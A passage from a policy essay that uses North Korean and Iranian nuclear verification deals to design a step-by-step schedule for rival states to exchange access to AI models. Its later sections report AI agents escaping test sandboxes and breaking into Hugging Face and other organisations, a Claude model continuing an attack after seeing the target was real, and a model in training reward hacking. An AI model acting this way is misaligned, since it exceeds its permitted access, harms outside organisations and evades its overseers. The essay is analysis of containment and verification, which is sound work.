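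The understanding lasted about a month. In November North Korea disputed that it had agreed to sampling. Sampling could have shown how much plutonium it had made, a question it had avoided since 1992. The Spokesman-Review's *Nuke talks with N. Korea hit roadblock* reported that most of October's supposed agreements were verbal understandings between the two chief negotiators. The six parties met for four days in December but failed to agree on a written protocol.

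They could not agree on the penalty either. The US State Department announced that all five of North Korea's partners would suspend fuel oil shipments until the North accepted a protocol. According to the Wilson Center, Russia's negotiator denied agreeing to this and said Russia would deliver its remaining 50,000 tons. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009 and tested a second device in May.

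"Action for action" works only if the parties agree on what counts as the action. The Americans had exchanged a public, written concession for an oral one, so they had no written record to cite when North Korea gave a different account of it. This is another reason for an access schedule to name the tests it permits.

### The interim deal with Iran

Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) signed an interim deal in November 2013. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, began to eliminate its stock of 20 percent uranium, and gave the IAEA daily access to its two main enrichment sites. (Reactor fuel usually needs 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb about 90.)

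The powers paid Iran mostly in money, which is much easier to divide into instalments than a reactor. Starting in February 2014, they released $4.2 billion of Iran's own frozen funds in eight instalments over six months. Six were worth $550 million each and two were worth $450 million each. Iran received one of the smaller instalments for diluting half of an agreed quantity of uranium, and the other once it had diluted all of it.

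The steps in the interim deal with Iran were close to Schelling's small instalments. If Iran had cheated in March, the powers could have withheld most of the money, and if they had stopped paying, Iran could have started enriching again. The deal was meant to last six months, but the parties extended it until the final agreement replaced it. Because the interim deal left the hardest questions to the final agreement, it is good evidence that small matched steps can hold a situation steady, but weaker evidence on whether they can resolve it.

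### The calendar of the 2015 agreement

The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), set a schedule of named days. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* and Arent Fox (2018) list the dates.

| Day | Date | Iran | The other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation | 14 July 2015 | Prepares to answer the IAEA's questions about past weapons work | Take the deal to the UN Security Council |
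| Adoption | 18 October 2015 | Starts to cut back its programme | Publish the legal basis for lifting sanctions |
| Implementation | 16 January 2016 | Accepts wider inspections | Lift the first round of sanctions |
| Transition | 18 October 2023 at the latest | Seeks to ratify the wider inspection rules | Lift a second round |
| Termination | 18 October 2025 at the latest | | Close the Security Council's file on Iran, unless the old resolutions have returned |

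Implementation Day had no fixed date because it depended on verification by the IAEA. Iran first removed about two-thirds of its 19,000 centrifuges, sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia and disabled the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. The IAEA inspected the results, and under *Annex V* of the agreement, sanctions relief took effect at the moment the agency confirmed them. The Americans had drafted their waivers in advance, so Iran did not have to wait for Washington after doing its part.

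Under the wider inspections, the IAEA could ask for access to sites Iran had not declared. If Iran objected, it and the agency had 14 days to settle the matter. A commission of the eight parties, including the European Union, then had seven days to decide by at least five votes, and Iran had three days to comply. The Americans and Europeans together had five votes, so Iran could delay an inspection for 24 days but could not count on Russia and China to block it.

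The negotiators also tried to avoid the mistake of 1994 by dealing with Iran's past weapons work at the start. In December 2015 the IAEA reported that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003, with some work continuing until 2009, and its board closed the inquiry. But sanctions relief required only that Iran answer the questions on time, not that the IAEA find the answers complete. The agency later found uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. Iran's failure to explain them was one of the main reasons the board found the country in breach of its obligations in June 2025. Early disclosure therefore does little good if the schedule advances regardless of what is disclosed.

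### How snapback was designed

The JCPOA set out what a party should do if it believed another was breaking the terms:

1. It complains to the joint commission, which has 15 days to resolve the matter.
2. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both get another 15 days.
3. The commission has five days to consider the board's opinion, which is not binding.
4. If the complaint is still unresolved, the party can stop carrying out its own commitments and notify the Security Council.
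5. The Council has 30 days to vote to keep the UN sanctions lifted. If it does not, they return.

The process takes about 65 days. In the last step, known as "snapback", the UN Security Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a single Western veto restores the sanctions. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but they cannot block this step. *Resolution 2231* (2015) gave the procedure legal force.

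Snapback was a severe penalty that restored either all the old UN sanctions or none, so it suited a major breach much better than a minor one, such as a slightly oversized stock of uranium. Iran also stated in the agreement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Iran had no comparable protection from snapback. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could complain to the commission, but its only remedy after that was to rebuild its programme.

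### Verified compliance and the American withdrawal

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, though Iran slightly exceeded the heavy water limit twice in 2016 and sent the excess abroad. The Trump administration certified Iran's compliance to Congress in April and July 2017.

Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018 anyway. He objected to its expiry dates and to what it left out, including Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. The inspections had worked, but they could only show whether Iran was complying, and Trump objected to the terms themselves. Barack Obama had not submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could leave without asking Congress.

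The United States restored its sanctions by November 2018 and threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran. European governments stayed in the deal but could not deliver the trade Iran had expected, because many of their companies left Iran.

Iran kept to the limits for another year. From May 2019 it abandoned them one at a time, at first about every 60 days, and said it would reverse each step if it got the promised relief.

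| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stopped observing the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water |
| July 2019 | Enriched above the limit of 3.67 percent |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site |
| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 percent |
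| February 2021 | Ended the wider inspections |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 percent |

This was a graduated schedule in reverse. The steps were public, the IAEA could measure them, and there was time to negotiate between them. But the United States did not restore sanctions relief in response. Iran's parliament also limited the government's room to compromise. After the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, it passed a law that required the government to end the wider inspections unless sanctions relief came quickly.

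Some of the steps were also less reversible than Iran claimed. It could dilute uranium and put centrifuges in storage, but its engineers would keep what they had learned from running more advanced machines. Once the wider inspections ended, the IAEA could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making, and it could not fully reconstruct the missing record.

### Snapback in 2025

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. Most members of the Security Council rejected the attempt because Washington had already left the agreement. Britain, France and Germany could still use snapback, but held back for years while they tried to save the deal.

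Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) cites an IAEA estimate that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent by June 2025. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms of such uranium could be enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran's stock could have supplied about ten. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day and the inspection never happened. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July.

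The three European governments started snapback on 28 August. They offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Snapback worked as its designers intended, since Russia and China could not block it. But both governments joined Iran in calling it invalid, and no voting rule could make them enforce sanctions they did not recognise. Although Iran had been exceeding the limits for six years, the Europeans' timing depended as much on snapback's expiry, due on 18 October, as on Iran's conduct. When they used it, inspectors had already lost access to the most important sites, and snapback did not restore that access.

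### The position in November 2026

A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but no other facility. The IAEA does not know where the enriched uranium is, how much remains, or exactly where the new Isfahan facility is. Nobody outside Iran can therefore rule out that it has diverted uranium to weapons, though these gaps do not prove that it has.

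On 13 November the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors, which it hoped would build confidence for a wider agreement. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

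At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, the Iranian state outlet Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The IAEA wants small steps to build trust, while Iran wants a political settlement before it takes the most important steps.

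### Unequal bargains and mutual access

Some of the problems came from exchanging unlike things. Nobody can say how many tons of fuel oil an inspection is worth, and a consortium of governments cannot build a reactor as quickly as an operator can shut one down. Two states that opened their AI models to each other would exchange the same kind of thing, even if one model was better, and neither would have to wait for a construction project.

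No independent body comparable to the IAEA exists to verify the steps in an exchange of access to AI models. The IAEA belonged to neither side of the Iran deal, and in 2017 even an American administration hostile to the deal relied on its findings. Without such a body, two states that disagreed about whether a step was complete would each cite their own reading of the text, as the United States and North Korea did in 2008.

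Mutual access would also change what a government loses by leaving. When Trump left the JCPOA, the IAEA kept its wider access in Iran for almost three more years because Iran stayed in the deal. Washington therefore still benefited from the inspections after it had ended the sanctions relief it gave in return. A government that left a mutual schedule would immediately lose access to its rival's models, unless they were open-weight, so its own evaluators would have a reason to argue against leaving.

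## When to move up, stop or step back

After each round of tests, the two governments would have to decide whether to move to the next step, stay at the current one or withdraw. If the agreement does not set criteria for those decisions, each side will suspect the other of choosing whatever suits it. Agreeing on the criteria in advance reduces that suspicion, as long as both sides can tell when they have been met.

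### Dates, records and needs

The simplest way to schedule a move to the next level of access is to set a date. Nobody has to judge the visitor's conduct, and both sides can prepare staff and machines. But access then expands even if the visitor has behaved badly, so dates work better for closing access than for opening it. If every permission lapses after four weeks unless both governments renew it, a host with doubts can decline to renew without accusing anyone.

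A record of verified conduct is better evidence that the next step is safe, but its value depends on how thoroughly someone checked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until it searched 141,006 test runs in late July. Six runs had caused all three incidents. Reading a random 5 percent of the runs would have given a 26 percent chance of finding at least one of the six, and a 95 percent chance would have required reading about 55,000 runs. A conduct trigger should therefore be based on how many checks a visitor has passed rather than how many weeks have gone by without a complaint.

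The trigger most closely tied to danger is a need for access, such as one created by a new model with much greater abilities. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, whose top score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a schedule that granted new access after every 7-point rise would do so about twice a year. Governments could dispute whether a rise was real because the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 161, for instance, with an uncertainty range of 158 to 169.

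The need to test a new model does not show that the visitor is trustworthy, and it arises just when the host has most to lose. It should lead to tests of that model at the step the parties have already reached. They should move to a deeper step only on a record of good conduct.

### Anthropic's suspension of cyber evaluations

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It identified three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

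Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the environment where the incidents began. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected. Anthropic, which investigated jointly with Irregular, blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. A rival state whose hospitals or banks had suffered the break-in might not believe that explanation.

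By 31 August, 39 days after the halt, Anthropic had resumed external evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices it asked outside testers to adopt:

- By default, the test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to break out of the sandbox under close human supervision.
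- The tester confirms that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions, and ends the run if the model goes outside those limits.

Anthropic restarted some work sooner than other work. It paused its internal cyber evaluations only briefly, but some high-risk training environments were still closed at the end of August, awaiting manual review.

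A schedule could copy the low bar for stopping, which was suspicion rather than proof, and the specific conditions for returning. The episode is less useful for deciding who should judge, because Anthropic stopped and restarted on its own authority. When it announced the restart, it was still planning an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Grounds for stopping

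Pausing access on suspicion is fair only if the pause is not a penalty. In the design below, either side can pause access immediately, but only a joint technical group can find that the other side broke the terms. The group has ten business days to decide. If it cannot agree, steps 0 to 2 reopen at half their previous limits, while steps 3 and 4 stay closed because a mistake there would harm the host far more.

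| Ground | Who can pause | Evidence | If the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed identity check | Visitor | Two failures in a row, on fresh prompts | The session resumes and the host's record stays clean |
| Queries outside the agreed scope | Host, for that subject only | The shared log and the list of permitted operations | The visitor gets the lost time back |
| Signs of distillation | Host, for that subject only | Volume, pattern and the visitor's sealed test plan | The same, and the host adjusts its alarm |
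| Serious incident | Either side | Logs, stolen credentials, network addresses | Tests restart one type at a time |
| Breach elsewhere in the relationship | Either government, with five days' notice | None required | Not applicable, since nobody alleges a breach of the schedule |

The rule of two failures protects an honest host from false alarms. If an identity test has a 5 percent false alarm rate and the visitor runs it every day for 20 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. If each alarm leads to a second, independent test, the chance that both tests fail on at least one of those days is about 5 percent. The rule will miss some brief substitutions, but a host that keeps using the wrong model will probably fail twice within a few days.

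The sealed plan lets a visitor justify its queries without revealing its tests beforehand. Before each round, the visitor writes down what it will ask and gives the host only a hash of each page. If the host challenges a burst of queries, the visitor shows it the relevant page, and the host can check the page against the hash to confirm that it was written before the round began.

Breaches in other areas of relations are the hardest grounds to regulate, because governments will restrict or stop access over them whatever the terms of the agreement. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recall that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 Hainan air collision. China also cancelled several military dialogues in 2022 after the US House speaker visited Taiwan.

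The latest chip dispute did less damage, though only talks were at stake. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week both leaders promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

If a schedule forbade political suspensions, a government that wanted one would look for a technical pretext, and its rival would stop trusting the checks. A no-fault suspension removes the need for a pretext. It closes access on both sides but leaves both states' records intact and keeps incident contacts working.

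### An illustrative schedule

The numbers in this illustrative schedule are invented. A round lasts 20 business days, and all access lapses at the end unless both governments renew it. In a clean round, both teams complete their planned tests and the joint group finds no breach.

| Step | Matching offer | Check | Condition for moving up | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Documents | Each side hands over its test methods on the same day | Each team tries the other's methods on an open-weight model with a planted behaviour | One clean round, with agreed error rates for the tests | Step 1 stays closed until the side at fault corrects its documents |
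| 1. Queries | 40,000 queries each to a model on public sale, at most 4,000 a day | Comparison with answers from ordinary accounts; shared log | Two clean rounds | Access closes and the parties start step 1 again |
| 2. Output probabilities | Probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens for 10,000 prompts each | The same fixed prompts at the start of every session | Two clean rounds, and a test machine that both sides have examined | Return to step 1 |
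| 3. Fine-tuning | 20 training runs each on the examined machine; only scores leave | Hash of the starting model; both sides watch the deletion of the retrained one | Three clean rounds, including one on a newer model | Return to step 1, with no more training runs on that model |
| 4. Internals | 200 approved tests each; no copy of the weights leaves | Sealed machine with pass-or-fail results; searches of staff | None: the parties repeat the tests on each new model | The test room closes, and the parties return to step 0 |

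A breach by one side closes access for both, since neither government is likely to keep its model open while the other's is closed. The parties return to step 1 after a breach at step 3 because they can no longer assume that the earlier rounds without a breach reflected good faith.

Reaching step 4 takes at least eight rounds, or 32 weeks, if nothing goes wrong and the test machine is ready. The machine would probably be the main source of delay.

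### A disputed spike in queries

Suppose the parties are in their second round at step 1. The visitor has been sending about 2,000 queries a day. One morning it sends 3,800 coding problems in an hour. This is still below the daily limit, but the host's software flags possible distillation.

An alarm like this is weak evidence. Suppose the visitor harvests answers on five of 100 days of testing. If the software flags four of those days and ten of the other 95, only four of its 14 alarms are correct. The host therefore has good reason to pause testing after an alarm, but not yet to punish the visitor.

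The host closes coding queries to the visitor, leaves other subjects open and tells the visitor's contact within the hour. The host's own evaluators lose coding queries to the visitor's model at the same time, which discourages false accusations. This deterrent is weaker when the visitor is China, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the host's evaluators can run their own copies.

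The visitor has one day to open the relevant page of its plan. If the page lists 3,800 variations on a request for attack code, the host restores access and gives back the lost day. If the plan contains no such test, the visitor might still be honest, because good evaluators follow up on unexpected results. The joint group then reads the log to judge whether the requests look like a safety test, such as thousands of variations on one attack, or like training data, such as thousands of unrelated exercises with requests for full solutions.

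If the group can't agree, coding queries resume at 2,000 a day. At that rate, a dishonest visitor would need 75 business days to collect the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. The host could accept that risk for the rest of one round and then refuse to renew.

Hosts can also be too forgiving. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. An official who wants the talks to succeed has an extra reason to dismiss a warning. Dismissing one should require a written reason and review by a second person.

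### An attack like the one on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack began during tests of cyber ability that OpenAI ran with some safeguards off. The agents were looking for material that would help them solve the tests. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese company and the United States and China had reached step 1. The middle column follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the triggers would require |
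|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet through a flaw in an internal software server; around then a team notices forbidden access | Pause that training run |
| 27 June | A tool flags agents scanning the internal network; staff trace it to a cyber evaluation and let it continue | Pause that evaluation |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of the server | Pause all cyber tests with agents and warn the other government |
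| 7 July | OpenAI restarts cyber evaluations after repairs | Restart only after a supervised escape test |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out through a different flaw and break into Hugging Face | The victim's government sends technical details to its counterpart |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | Developers in both countries search their logs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack | Tell the other government immediately |

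The wording of the trigger greatly affects when it applies. A trigger based on harm to an outside organisation would have applied on 11 July, when agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. One based on an agent leaving its permitted environment would have applied on 26 May, more than six weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

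The earlier trigger would also produce many minor alarms. When Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations, it found several faulty sandbox settings that its models had used, but none of these led to a break-in on an outside system. Such an alarm should therefore stop one evaluation, not the whole schedule.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July suggests that closing known holes is not a sufficient condition for returning. Staff had done that before the restart, and the agents found another hole within days. Anthropic's rule that the model must first try to escape is a better condition, though a failed attempt can't prove that no hole exists.

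For nine days after 11 July, OpenAI did not know that the attack was its own. If Beijing had asked Washington during that time whether an American company was responsible, a sincere denial would have been false. A safer first answer is "We are checking", with a deadline for a fuller one. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing evidence. Both investigations had found the same stolen credentials, and the same outside account and OpenAI server name appeared in Hugging Face's records. Two governments could compare hashes of such clues and learn only which ones they had in common.

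Matching clues would identify the agents but not prove that the attack was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Exchanging daily hashes of test logs before the incident would stop a host from inventing a cover story later, but it would not stop a state from disguising a deliberate attack as a test from the beginning.

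The two governments also need a channel for the message. Paul Triolo told VOA that unauthorised access by an agent was a likely reason for using the new US-China incident channel, but that both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report such events. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department and CAISI run the American end, and the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration the Chinese one. They note that the existing military telephone line requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. That is a long wait compared with the Hugging Face attack, the worst of which lasted three days.

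Their channel would be used to share technical facts, with blame left to others, so the joint group would still have to investigate. The group should choose which dates to examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period leaves out the alarms of May and June.

A visiting team would probably not have detected the danger in advance, because step 1 covers only models sold to the public, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The duty to report incidents therefore has to cover every model a host runs, including those it will not open to visitors.

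Hiding the escape would breach the schedule, though the escape itself would not. The two sides would stop tests that let agents act on outside systems but keep ordinary queries open, because the visitor would have even more reason to query the host's models. Agent tests could then resume one type at a time, much as OpenAI decided on each kind of work separately.

### What rollback leaves behind

In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy. A host cannot erase a visitor's notes and memories in this way.

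The threat of rollback also weakens as the schedule advances, because the visitor has less left to learn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a visitor values everything it could learn about a model at 100 points: 40 from queries, 10 from output probabilities, 30 from fine-tuning and 20 from internals. At the start, cheating puts all 100 at risk. After step 3, it risks only the last 20, so cheating to gain 25 becomes worthwhile. If the visitor also expects access to a new model worth another 50, it still has 70 to lose. Late in the schedule, the host's threat therefore depends mostly on withholding access to models it has not yet built.

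States can take back some knowledge if they delay its release. At steps 3 and 4, the visitor's scores could stay in the test room until the end of the round, and both sides could destroy them if the joint group found a breach. This would not erase what inspectors remember, and it would not work for ordinary queries, because evaluators need each answer before they can write the next question.

Some of what a visitor learns loses value with time. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Once Chinese developers have matched an American model's ability, the secret of how that model achieves it may be worth little to China. A host could therefore open the internals of last year's model at much lower risk than this year's. The visitor would learn less about current dangers, though, and the host would still risk exposing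 attacks that also work on its newer models.

### A model, a developer or a state

Models are replaced too quickly for trust to depend on any one of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median duration of about seven weeks. At that pace, four or five models would gain and lose the lead during the 32 weeks the illustrative schedule takes to reach step 4.

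Test results apply to a particular model. In Anthropic's three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated cases, not a controlled comparison, but they are reason enough not to assume that one model's good behaviour carries over to the next. Even tests of the right model can miss a problem. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

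A developer that keeps complete logs, checks its sandboxes and reports its mistakes will probably do so for its next release too. Approval of a test room and its staff should therefore stay with the developer from one model to the next, but it should not pass automatically to another company, even in the same country.

A developer can't promise access that its government may withdraw, as the June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos showed. Only the two states can renew the schedule, match a step or suspend it, so the record of kept promises has to be theirs. If a developer breaks the terms and its government reports the breach, the penalty could fall on that developer alone. If the government ordered or hid the breach, both states would return to an earlier step. This gives each government a reason to report breaches by its own companies.

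When an approved developer replaces a model, the visitor could spend a week repeating the identity checks and the main step 1 tests, then continue at the step already reached. If a new model arrived every seven weeks, these repeat checks would take about one week in seven. A model much more capable than its predecessor would need a full round, and a developer new to the schedule would start at step 1.
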